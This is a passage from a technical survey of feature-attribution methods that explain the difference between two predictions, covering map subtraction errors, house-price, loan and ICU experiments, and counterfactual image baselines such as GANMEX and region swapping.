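| Sum of the two rows | (2.5, 2.5) | (4, 1) |
| Dora and Finn | (2.5, 2.5) | (3, 2) |

Subtracting maps with a fixed baseline guarantees that a company's twelve monthly explanations add up, feature by feature, to its explanation for the year.

Direct comparison is the better choice when someone asks what caused a gap and the second input is a natural reference. Xu and colleagues argue that if two houses differ in only one feature, that feature should receive the whole difference in predicted price. Direct comparison always satisfies this condition, while subtraction gave Dora's income only half of the gap.

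Sometimes there is no sensible third input to use as a baseline. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service with two data centres. From one minute to the next, the first went from 40 successful requests out of 50 to 45 out of 50, and the second from 10 out of 20 to 55 out of 100. Both centres improved, yet the overall success rate fell from 71.4% to 66.7%. An all-zeros baseline doesn't work here, because a service with no requests has no success rate. With the earlier minute as the baseline and each centre as one feature, the Shapley values are +5.2 percentage points for the first centre and −10.0 for the second. The second centre lowered the overall rate because it still had the lower success rate and now handled two thirds of the requests.

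Treating each centre as one feature avoids impossible combinations, such as 55 successes out of 20 requests. Mei and Lin recommend such grouping whenever inputs make sense only together, although it hides how much credit each input in the group receives.

A similar dispute concerns comparing two versions of a model on the same input. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) subtracts the versions' maps, using the same baseline and class for both. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing separate explanations does not establish how an update changed the model's behaviour, and calls for methods that explain the change itself.

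### Mistakes in subtracting maps

Even for a model without interactions, a careless subtraction can give the wrong answer. The first bank's approval maps against all zeros are (10, −3, 4) for Anna and (4, −9, 4) for Ben. The correct difference is (6, 6, 0), so any other result in this table comes from a mistake:

| Procedure | Income | Debt | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the approval maps | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
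| Use a different baseline for each applicant | 14 | 0 | 4 | 18 |
| Take absolute values first | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract Ben's refusal map from Anna's approval map | 10 | −15 | 4 | −1 |

In the second row, Anna's baseline is all zeros and Ben's is the average applicant. The baselines' scores no longer cancel, so the total is off by the 6-point difference between them. Kim and colleagues faced this problem in designing Shifted Window Integrated Gradients (SWING), which uses the window just before each prediction as its baseline, so two predictions have different baselines. SWING subtracts the maps twice, using first one baseline for both maps and then the other, and averages the results, which restores the correct total.

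Taking absolute values before subtracting makes Ben's debt look like an advantage. Debt lowers his score by 9 points and Anna's by 3, so the signed difference is 6 points in her favour. With absolute values, it becomes 3 − 9 = −6. A feature that adds 6 points for one input and removes 6 for the other would show a difference of zero, although it accounts for 12 points of the gap. Taking absolute values after subtracting keeps the size of each difference and loses only its direction.

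The last row mixes two class scores. Its total is Anna's approval score of 11 minus Ben's refusal score of 12, a gap neither applicant asked about. Anna and Ben have worked equally long, but years in the job gets 4 points because only the approval score includes it. Both maps must explain the same quantity, whether that is one class's score or the margin. Kim and colleagues use the class whose probability rises most between the two times. They also allow the top class's probability at the later time minus the top class's probability at the earlier time, but this can hide a large change. If a patient goes from a 90% probability of being healthy to a 90% probability of respiratory failure, the difference is zero.

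Rescaling each map separately can also remove the gap. Dividing Dora's map (3, 3) and Emil's map (1, 1) by their totals gives (0.5, 0.5) for both, so their difference is zero although Dora scores three times as high. The rescaled maps show that income and years contribute in the same proportions to both scores, but not why one score is higher. Dividing by a negative total also reverses every sign. Ben's approval score is −1, so dividing his map by it would turn his debt's −9 into +9. A plotting program that stretches each heatmap to its own maximum creates a similar problem for anyone comparing the colours. Dividing both maps by the same positive number avoids these problems.

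When the maps are estimates, subtracting them also combines their random errors. If each attribution has an independent error of typical size σ, their difference has an error of about 1.4σ. For example, attributions of 50 and 49 with an error of 1 each give a difference of 1 with an error of 1.4, which is too uncertain to show which attribution is larger. Some of the error cancels if both maps use the same random orders and, when the baseline is an average, the same sample of references. In a direct comparison, shared features have no sampling error.

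Integrated Gradients has a numerical error instead, because a computer evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points. With ten equally spaced points, the last of them at the input, Dora's map is (3.3, 3.3) and Emil's is (1.1, 1.1). Their difference adds up to 4.4 instead of 4. Mei and Lin recommend monitoring the gap between the total of the attributions and the actual change in the score, and adding points if the gap is too large. Each map should be checked separately before subtracting, because two equal errors would cancel in the total of the difference and go unnoticed.

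## What do tests on house prices, loans and patient records show?

Estate agents often value a house by finding a similar one that sold recently and adjusting its price for the differences. Xu and colleagues, from the property company Zillow and the University of Notre Dame, modelled their method on this practice. Pairwise Shapley Values explains a house's predicted price by using another real house as the baseline. In one example, a house is 430 square feet smaller than the baseline house, which lowers the prediction by 27,000 dollars, and its traffic-noise rating is two units lower, which raises the prediction by 38,000 dollars.

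Maps that use the whole training set as the baseline are harder to interpret. For one house of 1,360 square feet, a Shapley map that averages over the training houses subtracted 97,000 dollars for floor area, while a version that allows for correlations between features subtracted 316,000 dollars. Neither map shows what floor area counts as normal.

### Changing only the floor area

Xu and colleagues trained a model on house sales in King County, Washington, from January 2020 to October 2023. For sales in December 2023, half of its predictions were within about 11% of the actual price. They then made copies of 500 of the December houses and changed only the floor area, by up to 250 square feet in either direction. An attribution method that compares a house with its copy should therefore assign the whole change in predicted price to floor area.

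Comparing each house directly with its copy always attributed the whole change to the feature that had been altered. Explaining the two versions separately and subtracting the maps attributed part of the change to other features, especially with the method that accounts for correlations. When a feature had the same value in two houses, direct comparison always gave it exactly zero, while the other methods did so inconsistently.

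Direct comparison was certain to pass both tests, because for any model it satisfies completeness and gives zero to features with equal values in both inputs. The tests are more informative about subtraction, because they show that interactions in an ordinary price model are strong enough to make subtraction shift credit to features that did not change.

### Dollars per square foot

In another test, Xu and colleagues measured the apparent value of a square foot. For each of 500 random pairs of houses, they subtracted one attribution map from the other and divided the difference in floor area's attribution by the difference in floor area. They then compared the houses in the same pairs directly, and repeated this with pairs of similar houses.

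| Procedure | Partner | Mean ($ per sq ft) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract two maps against the training data | Random | 172 | 239 |
| Direct comparison | Random, same pairs | 191 | 135 |
| Direct comparison | Similar by a general measure | 189 | 139 |
| Direct comparison | Comparable by estate agents' criteria | 189 | 139 |

Direct comparison reduced the spread by more than 40%. The example of the bank that multiplies income by years in the job shows one way subtraction can widen the spread. Suppose Emil had 1.9 years in his job instead of 2. Subtracting his all-zeros map from Dora's would credit 2.05 points to the 0.1-year difference between them, or 20.5 points per year. A direct comparison would credit 0.2 points to it, or 2 per year. Similarly, when two houses have almost the same floor area, dividing by that small difference magnifies any credit that subtraction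 misplaces.

Random partners gave almost the same spread as comparable ones, so the improvement came from comparing two houses directly and not from matching them well. The three direct comparisons differed only slightly. Xu and colleagues write that the differences were not significant, although the p-values in their table are all below 0.02.

Xu and colleagues also counted how often attributions had the expected sign, such as positive for extra floor area. Direct comparison met these expectations most often, and results tended to be better when the two inputs were more similar. However, the count also treated zero as correct for features with equal values in both inputs, and direct comparison always gives zero for those features.

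Neither a narrow spread nor an expected sign proves that a map is faithful to the model. A model may add 50 dollars per square foot to its price estimate for one house and 500 for another, and a faithful map would then have a wide spread. If the model had wrongly learned that extra space lowers the price of some houses, a faithful map would give the space a negative sign for those houses. A method that assigned 189 dollars to every square foot would pass both tests without using the model.

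Direct comparison was also fast. Explaining one house took 0.08 seconds, compared with 1.83 seconds for a map averaged over all the training houses and 0.19 seconds for TreeSHAP, a Shapley method designed for decision trees. A map against an all-zeros baseline also took 0.08 seconds, so the speed comes from using a single baseline, whether or not it is a real house. Xu and colleagues had not yet added the shortcut of skipping features with the same value in both houses. They also warn that an unusual house may have no suitable house to compare it with.

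### Subtracting two applicants tree by tree

With gradient-boosted models, a common type, one can compare two inputs without creating hybrids. Such a model consists of many small decision trees. Each tree puts an applicant through a series of yes-or-no tests that ends at a leaf, which holds a number. The model's score is the sum of these numbers. In *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, Luzio (2026) explains the gap between two applicants' scores by subtracting their leaf values in each tree. Trees in which both reach the same leaf contribute zero, and the other differences add up to the gap.

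This total is exact up to rounding error. In 2,060 comparisons, the sum of the entries matched the gap to within 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. A bank's auditor can therefore check the sum without access to the model.

But people want to know about features, not trees. Luzio gives each tree's difference to the feature at which the two applicants' paths first separate. An equal-valued feature gets zero under this rule, because two applicants with the same value always pass or fail a test together. Beyond that, the rule is a convention. Suppose a tree adds 1 point for applicants with an income above 3 and a debt below 2, and nothing for anyone else. Anna, with an income of 5 and a debt of 1, gets the point. Ben, with an income of 2 and a debt of 3, does not. The tree can test either feature first:

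| Map of Anna against Ben | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that tests income first | 1 | 0 |
| Tree that tests debt first | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, for either tree | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both trees give every applicant the same score, yet Luzio's rule produces opposite maps. The total is correct in both maps, but how it is divided between the features depends on how the training algorithm happened to arrange the tests.

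### A contribution is not the effect of a change

Luzio applied the method to a public set of applications for home-equity credit. The model gave one applicant a 15.1% probability of approval, below the 50% needed. The table compares this applicant with another whose probability was 73.3%. The last column shows how much the first applicant's score would rise if only the feature in that row changed to the second applicant's value.

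| Feature | Applicant | Partner | Contribution | Effect of changing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit in use (%) | 81 | 0 | 2.260 | 1.110 |
| Average age of accounts (months) | 38 | 74 | 0.182 | 0.291 |
| Age of oldest account (months) | 85 | 160 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| Instalment loans with a balance | 1 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| Instalment debt still owed (%) | missing | 84 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
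| Sum | | | 2.734 | 1.524 |

The contributions add up to the gap between the two applicants, but the separate effects add up to little more than half of it. The features interact, so paying off the credit cards has a larger effect for someone who also has older accounts. Changing one feature can also move the applicant to a different leaf in trees that the rule assigned to another feature.

The scores are log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal. Paying off the cards adds 1.110 to the applicant's score, which raises the probability of approval to only about 35%, so the loan would still be refused. Someone who read the contribution of 2.260 as a prediction would expect paying off the cards to be enough, because adding 2.260 would raise the probability to about 63%.

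Luzio uses these tables in a method called COACH, which advises applicants on how to obtain a different decision. COACH carefully chooses a past applicant whom the model accepts and recommends copying that person's values on the features in the table. On five datasets, the model accepted at least 97.7% of the resulting profiles. The success rate barely changed when Luzio used an arbitrary accepted applicant instead, so copying most of the relevant values from any accepted person tends to produce an acceptable profile.

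Many of these changes are impossible. The applicant in the table, for example, cannot make the average account three years older. Luzio therefore retested the advice on three of the datasets with features such as age and settled debts held fixed. Success fell to 57% for COACH and 41% for NICE, a competing method that changes as few features as possible. Most of COACH's lead came from considering which changes were feasible when choosing partners, a step that Luzio could add only to COACH. When both methods dropped impossible changes after choosing a partner, success was 45% for COACH and 41% for NICE.

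### Why a complete map may say nothing about small changes

Methods other than Luzio's rule can also produce gaps like the one between 2.260 and 1.110. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients can fail to beat guessing at predicting how a model responds to a small change in one feature.

Two hypothetical banks score applicants on income alone. The first bank's score is 2 × income. The second bank's score rises by 3 points per unit of income up to an income of 4, then falls by 2 points per unit. Both banks give a score of 10 at an income of 5 and a score of 0 at an income of 0, so by completeness income must receive 10 points in both maps. But if an applicant with an income of 5 earned slightly more, their score would rise at the first bank and fall at the second.

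The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Here, linear means that if the score is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Suppose someone wants to tell two kinds of behaviour apart near an input x, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. The person looks only at the map and applies some rule to decide. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it recognises falling models, and its specificity is the probability that it recognises rising ones, each for the model on which it does worst. For every possible rule,

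specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin already achieves a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, so the map adds nothing to this guarantee.

The result requires two conditions. First, the baseline, or at least some members of a baseline population, must have a value for the feature outside the range of small changes being considered. Second, the possible models must include continuous piecewise linear functions that can change slope between that range and the baseline. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and their maps do show how they respond to changes. Boosted trees do not strictly meet it either, because their scores move in steps, although one can build similar counterexamples from step functions.

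Using a real person or house as the baseline does not by itself avoid the theorem. If Anna's income is 5 and Ben's is 2, comparing them directly does not show how Anna's score would change if her income were 5.2. The altered houses are a special case. If two houses differ only by 50 square feet of floor area, the attribution for floor area is exactly the effect of that change, but not necessarily the effect of a change of 20 or 100 square feet.

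The theorem is a worst-case result, so trained models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They used maps to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They checked these judgments by moving each feature by up to 10% of its range and running the model. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method they tried did about as well as guessing.

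Their remedy is to run the model on the changes of interest, as Luzio did for the last column of the loan table. This takes little compute for a few specific changes, but much more for every combination of many features. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model reacts to small changes in ten watermark pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs.

### One patient at two times

The two inputs can also come from the same patient. If a hospital model predicts a 40% risk, the reaction should be different if the risk was 10% an hour ago than if it was 70%. To explain such changes, *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) compares the current prediction with the one the model would make without the newest measurements.

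For a model that cannot handle missing values, DeltaSHAP fills each gap with the last known value. It then adds the new measurements in random orders and estimates each one's Shapley value by averaging how much it changes the prediction. The result is close to a direct comparison of the patient now with the patient at the last reading. An unchanged heart rate gets a score of zero, unless the model's input also marks which values are new. A fall in blood pressure gets a positive score if it raised the predicted risk and a negative score if it lowered it.

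DeltaSHAP's map covers only new measurements, which makes it short and quick to compute, but its numbers may not add up to the change in the prediction that a doctor saw on the screen. The previous prediction also used an hour of older data that has since dropped out of the window, and DeltaSHAP removes the new measurements without restoring that hour.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database, using a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. They report that its explanations scored up to 62% better than those of existing methods and that its running time was 33% shorter. The 62% is based on metrics they introduced in the same paper, which track how predictions change as the most and least important measurements are removed.

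### Fourteen methods and a path through the past

The same researchers and two others (Kim et al.) then developed Delta-XAI and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It adapts 14 attribution methods, not including DeltaSHAP, to explain a change in a prediction. It does this with the wrapper function described earlier, which outputs the second prediction minus the first, so that each method can be applied to the change as if it were an ordinary score. Ten of the methods needed no other modification.

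The wrapper matters most for methods that are not linear, such as Dynamask. Kim and colleagues ranked the measurements by importance, removed the top 50 one at a time and added up the resulting changes in the wrapper's output. The total, multiplied by 1,000, was 0.14 when they subtracted two Dynamask maps and 11.72 when they applied Dynamask to the wrapper. For Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, subtraction and the wrapper give the same map.

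Delta-XAI also includes SWING, the form of Integrated Gradients that uses past windows as baselines. With an all-zeros baseline, the straight path passes through combinations of measurements that no patient would have. SWING instead moves through the patient's own past, one window at a time. To explain a change between hours 47 and 48, it starts from the windows that end at hours 46 and 47 and follows four routes:

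| Route | Weight |
|---|---|
| From window 46 through 47 to 48 | +1/2 |
| From window 47 to 48 | +1/2 |
| From window 46 to 47 | −1/2 |
| From window 47 to itself | −1/2 |

The stretch from 46 to 47 appears once as a positive term and once as a negative term, the last route has no length, and the stretch from 47 to 48 appears twice with a weight of one half. When a vital sign's attributions are added up over all the hours, the 46 to 47 terms cancel and only the stretch from 47 to 48 remains. For each vital sign as a whole, SWING therefore compares the two windows directly. The extra routes affect only how the credit is spread over the hours, because SWING matches measurements by when they were taken, not by their position in the window.

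Comparing SWING with ordinary Integrated Gradients therefore also tests whether it is better to compare two inputs directly or to subtract their baseline maps. Kim and colleagues ran this comparison on MIMIC-III, using a neural network that predicts deterioration from 48 hours of data. They removed the 50 most important measurements, which should change the output a lot, and separately the 50 least important, which should change it little. They also correlated the attributions with the changes in output.

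| Method | Removing the top 50 (higher is better) | Removing the bottom 50 (lower is better) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 | 0.17 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | 0.21 |
| Dynamask | 11.72 | 53.07 | 0.04 |
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 0.40 |

WinIT, an earlier method for time series, was the best of the 14 at finding measurements whose removal changed the output, but SWING did better on all three measures. SWING also scored highest on all three in records from the PhysioNet 2019 sepsis challenge, where its correlation was 0.32 and the next best was 0.16.

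In both sets of records, every method except SWING ranked the measurements backwards, since removing those it ranked lowest changed the output more than removing those it ranked highest. The replacement values may be part of the reason. Kim and colleagues replaced each removed measurement with the previous one, because zeros and averages produced less realistic data. If zero stands for an average heart rate and a patient's heart rate has just fallen to average, Integrated Gradients with an all-zeros baseline gives the new reading no credit, but replacing it with the earlier, higher one may change the prediction considerably. A high heart rate that has been steady for hours may get a lot of credit, even though replacing it with the previous reading changes nothing.

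SWING also uses earlier readings as its reference, so the test measures what SWING computes. That is reasonable if a doctor wants to know which recent changes moved the prediction, but it is not neutral evidence that SWING describes the model better in general. The test also did not account for the signs of the attributions, although doctors need to know whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk.

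SWING's advantage also depended on the time between the two predictions. When they were 24 hours apart, removing the 50 measurements SWING ranked highest changed the output by 41.07, a weaker result than the 45.75 for Integrated Gradients. SWING still did better when the 50 lowest-ranked measurements were removed, where a smaller change is better. The output changed by 60.29 for SWING and 103.48 for Integrated Gradients. SWING took 0.35 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.08 for Integrated Gradients.

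### Changes in a datacenter

That computation adds up when a model makes a new prediction every few seconds. In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) apply SWING to models that detect faults in a datacenter. Their program computes a new map only when the fault score is unusually far from its recent average, when the sensor readings shift, or when the last map is too old. Otherwise it shows the last map and labels it as old.

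In 48 hours of simulated data with a reading every 10 seconds, the program computed a new map for 8.09% of the temperature predictions and 4.63% of the power predictions. In a shorter timing test, it reduced the average time per explanation from 62.59 to 9.75 milliseconds, a factor of 6.42. It produced at least one new map during 12 of the 13 faults in the test period. However, an old map does not explain the latest change, and its numbers may not add up to that change.

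Rajkumar and colleagues also tested the maps themselves on 50 temperature predictions made during faults. They replaced up to eight of the readings that the map ranked as most important with average values in both windows, and measured how much this reduced the change in the score. A larger reduction means the map had found readings responsible for more of the change.

| Method | Average reduction in the change |
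|---|---|
| Shapley value (KernelSHAP) | 0.0261 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zeros baseline, maps subtracted | 0.0236 |
| LIME | 0.0106 |
| Integrated Gradients, previous window as baseline | 0.0061 |
| SWING | −0.0154 |

The change grew slightly on average with the readings SWING chose. SWING did worse than KernelSHAP, subtracted Integrated Gradients and LIME (which fits a simple model around the input), and the 95% intervals for these three differences excluded zero. But the interval for each method's own average included zero, so none of the five clearly found the readings behind the change.

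This result does not directly contradict the hospital-records result, because Rajkumar and colleagues used simulated data, a single training run and baselines from five steps earlier instead of one. In the Delta-XAI experiments, baselines from further back generally made SWING less accurate. Those experiments also replaced removed readings with averages, not previous values, so a steady but unusual temperature could count as important. SWING's lead on patient records may therefore be due as much to how the experiments defined a removed measurement as to the method's path through past values.

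## How should the second image be chosen when the two do not line up?

The same pixel can show a beak in one bird photograph and sky in another. If one photograph serves as the baseline for the other, the map assigns attribution to differences in pose and background as well as species. Some methods avoid this by generating a second image that differs from the first in little besides its class. Others match regions of two real photographs regardless of position, or compare the concepts that a network detects in each.

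### What misaligned pixels do to a map

In this example, each picture is a row of three pixels, each with a number for how red it is. A classifier's score for a red-beaked species is the value of the reddest pixel, wherever it is in the picture. The first picture has a bright red beak on the left, (1, 0, 0), and scores 1. The table gives the Shapley values of its pixels with three different pictures as the baseline.

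| Second picture | Its score | Left | Middle | Right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duller beak on the left, (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Duller beak on the right, (0, 0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| The first picture mirrored, (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

When the beaks are in the same place, the map shows how much the brighter beak adds. When the duller beak is on the right, the total is still 0.4, but the map splits it into 0.7 and −0.3. In the last row, both pictures show the same bird and get the same score, yet the map highlights two pixels only because the bird faces the other way.

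The artificial pictures used to compute these numbers are also unrealistic. Switching the left pixel first produces a bird with two beaks, and switching the right pixel first produces a bird with none. In the mirrored comparison, the midpoint of the straight-line path used by Integrated Gradients has two half-faded beaks, (0.5, 0, 0.5). A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may have had no similar training examples, but its scores for these pictures determine the map.

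Real photographs usually differ in their backgrounds too. Some of that difference may be evidence, since a classifier can learn to recognise seabirds by the water around them. A pixel-by-pixel comparison can't separate this evidence from the effect of misalignment, such as one image having sky where the other has a beak.

### Generating a partner

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, generate the second image. They want a baseline that belongs to a chosen target class, looks realistic and stays close to the original. For an image x and a target class t, the ideal baseline b minimises

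‖x − b‖ − log R(b) − log Sₜ(b),

where R(b) is the probability that b is a realistic image and Sₜ(b) is the classifier's probability for class t. The first term keeps b close to x. The other two grow when b looks artificial or when the classifier doubts that it belongs to t.

GANMEX trains a generator instead of solving this for each image. The generator is adapted from an image-translation network called StarGAN and trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Shih and colleagues changed StarGAN to use the classifier under study to check whether the output belongs to the target class, and they added a penalty for changing pixels. An ordinary method such as Integrated Gradients then explains the margin between the two classes, with the generated image as the baseline. For example, to show why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, GANMEX generates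 a 6 that keeps the C-shaped left side of the 0, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The map is then concentrated on the strokes that changed.

A simpler option is to pick the training image of the target class that is closest to x. How much the generator improves on this depends on how varied the images are, as the average distances from the original show:

| Baseline | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Small photographs (CIFAR10) |
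|---|---|---|---|
| GANMEX | 7.17 | 3.42 | 6.89 |
| Nearest training image | 7.18 | 5.94 | 10.54 |
| Random image of the target class | 10.32 | 15.44 | 19.01 |
| All zeros | 9.28 | 26.52 | 29.04 |

In another test, Shih and colleagues used pictures of a pizza or a stop sign pasted onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest, and treated each of the four combinations as a class. If two classes share a background, only the object separates them, so the attribution should fall on the object. They divided the average absolute attribution per pixel in the shared area by the same average in the area that differed, so a lower ratio is better.

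| Baseline for Integrated Gradients | Classes differ in object | Classes differ in background |
|---|---|---|
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |
| Average over random images of the target class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| Nearest training image | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| All zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 |

GANMEX did best in both columns, but its value of 1.027 means the shared object still received slightly more attribution per pixel than the background that separated the classes.

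Much of the improvement over an all-zeros baseline seems to come from using any image of the target class. In a test that inverted the 100 highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the margin fell, Integrated Gradients scored 0.298 on CIFAR10 with a baseline of zeros, 0.485 with the nearest training image, 0.494 with GANMEX, and 0.516 with the average over random target images. That average also beat GANMEX on all three datasets when the researchers changed one pixel at a time.

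The generator has to be trained with the classifier for the maps to reflect what the classifier has learned. Shih and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of a digit classifier with random numbers, layer by layer. With an all-zeros baseline, the maps still showed the outline of the digit, although the classifier no longer recognised digits. The GANMEX baselines and maps broke up, as they should. When the generator instead learned the classes without the classifier, its baselines and maps barely changed, because they showed what separates the classes in the data regardless of what the classifier does.

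GANMEX assumes that the generator changes what the classifier uses to separate the classes and little else. The generator can break this assumption by adding irrelevant differences. In a test with coloured digits, a generator without the penalty on changed pixels sometimes turned a red digit into a green one, although colour had nothing to do with the class. The attribution step gives little credit to changes the classifier ignores, but it can't remove an irrelevant change that affects the score.

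The generator can also omit differences. If changing the beak is enough to change the predicted species, the generator need not alter the wings. Unchanged pixels get zero attribution, even if the classifier also relies on the wings. The map may therefore show one change that is sufficient to switch the class and miss the others. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* and QuAC, both described below, search for the part of a generator's changes that is responsible for the new decision.

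More recent generators restrict where changes can occur. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, object that earlier methods made entangled changes scattered across the image, so they allow changes only inside a region chosen beforehand. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) uses an attribution map to choose the region and keeps the background fixed. Fixing the background prevents accidental changes to it, but if the attribution map misses a feature, the generated image cannot reveal it.

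The GANMEX generators took 5 to 24 hours to train, after which each baseline took 9 to 96 milliseconds to generate. Shih and colleagues report that baseline quality depends on the number of classes, the number of images per class, image size and task difficulty.

### Swapping regions between two real photographs

A real photograph used as the second image contains no invented features. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) look for the smallest set of regions that changes the classifier's decision when copied from the second photograph into the first. The regions can come from anywhere in the second photograph, so a beak at its top left can replace one at the bottom right of the first.

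They split the network in two. The first part, f, turns a photograph into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers. For their bird classifier, the grid has 7 × 7 cells with 512 numbers each. The second part computes the class probabilities from the grid. With a first photograph I and a second photograph I′, the edited grid is

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′).

The vector a has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The matrix P rearranges the cells of the second photograph, so any cell can go into any position, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. The aim is to change the decision by replacing as few cells as possible.

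Checking every set of swaps would take too long, so the algorithm proceeds greedily:

1. Try each of the 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible single swaps.
2. Keep the one that raises the probability of the second photograph's class the most.
3. Repeat with the remaining cells until that class has the highest probability.

The result is a list of swaps, not an attribution map. Each swap raises the log-probability of the second class by a known amount, and the gains add up to the total rise. But they are not Shapley values, because they come from a single order of swaps.

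On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, changing the decision took an average of 7.4 swaps when the second species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it resembled the first. The choice of photograph mattered less than the choice of species. The algorithm picked the same cell of the first photograph for its first swap in 78% of comparisons between different photographs of one species, but in 42% of those between different species.

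The swapped cells lay on the bird 97% of the time, but they showed the same labelled body part in both birds only 20% of the time. In one failure, the algorithm replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. That swap may affect the classifier most, but it doesn't help a person see how the species differ.

### Requiring the same body part

In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) add a preference for matching parts. A separate network, which learned from unlabelled images, describes each cell. From these descriptions they estimate m(i, j), the probability that cell j of the second photograph shows the same part as cell i of the first. Each step then picks the swap that maximises

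log p(second class) + 0.4 × log m(i, j).

They also let the algorithm take cells from several photographs of the second species, since a single photograph may not show the part that matters. To save time, they consider only the 10% of cell pairs that match best. The table shows the effect of these changes on CUB with the VGG-16 network.

| Search | Same part in both birds | Swaps needed | Seconds |
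|---|---|---|---|
| Any region, one second photograph | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Preference for the same part, one second photograph | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| Any region, several second photographs | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| Preference for the same part, several photographs, best 10% of pairs | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The first row is the method of Goyal and colleagues. With one second photograph, the preference for matching parts raised the number of swaps needed to change the classifier's decision from 5.5 to 6.8. Swaps that make no anatomical sense changed the decision more easily, so the more readable explanation is a less direct account of what changes that decision.

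Even the full method matched the same part only about a third of the time. A better matching network might not help much, because replacing the network with a detector trained on labelled body parts raised the share of matches by only 0.2 percentage points when a single second photograph was used.

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) restrict the search further in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. They outline the object with a segmentation model and allow swaps only inside the outline, starting with the cells that an attribution map ranks highest. With a ResNet-50 network on CUB, this reduced the average number of swaps from 3.2 with Vandenhende and colleagues' method to 3.0, while the share of swaps with matching parts fell slightly, from 30.2% to 29.1%. The outline keeps irrelevant patches of sky out of the explanation, but it also hides any real use of the background,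 so it is unsuitable for checking whether a classifier recognises seabirds by the water.

### When a region carries information about the whole image

Region swapping also assumes that the numbers in a cell describe what is visible there. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, show that this assumption can fail badly in vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and let each patch draw on all the others. They took correctly classified birds from CUB and replaced one part, such as the head, with the same part of a bird from the second most likely species. They made 1,040 such swaps in two versions of a network, one that encoded each part separately and one that let information flow across the whole image.

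| Result of the swap | Parts encoded separately | Information shared across the image |
|---|---|---|
| New part favours its own species | 64.7% | 11.3% |
| New part favours the original bird's species | 3.1% | 86.3% |
| Prediction changes to the new part's species | 17.2% | 5.7% |

In the second version, the network processed the new part in the context of the old bird and mostly treated it as belonging to that bird's species. Swaps near the end of a network, as in the algorithm of Goyal and colleagues, carry the opposite risk. A cell copied from the beak may already contain evidence about the head or the wings, and the explanation will attribute that evidence to the beak. Words at a late layer of a text encoder can mix evidence in the same way.

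Tomczyk and colleagues avoid both problems with a classifier that encodes each part in isolation and scores pairs of parts as separate terms. Its accuracy on CUB was 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for a version that shares information between parts. In the swap experiment, exchanging one term of the explanation predicted the new decision every time, compared with 84.4% of the time for the other version. Two birds can therefore be compared part by part, but only with a classifier built this way, so the method can't explain an existing network.

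### Combining three maps

SCOUT, a method by Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), avoids the search. It starts from ordinary attribution maps, which are often too broad to separate similar species. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) reports that these maps often look similar for correctly classified and misclassified images. SCOUT narrows them by multiplying three maps of the same photograph: the map for the predicted class, the complement of the map for the other class, and a map of the classifier's confidence. The complement at each location is the map's highest value minus the value there. One possible measure of confidence is the highest class probability.

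In an invented example, a user wants to distinguish a cardinal in a photograph from a summer tanager. Males of both species are red, but only the cardinal has a crest.

| Map | Crest | Breast | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cardinal" | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| "Summer tanager" | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Complement of "summer tanager" | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Product of "cardinal", complement and confidence | 57.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

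The breast has the highest value in the cardinal map but a low value in the product, because it supports the tanager just as much. SCOUT then reverses the two classes, computes the same product for a photograph of a tanager, and highlights the strongest region in each photograph. Like other products of attributions, these values do not add up to a difference in score.

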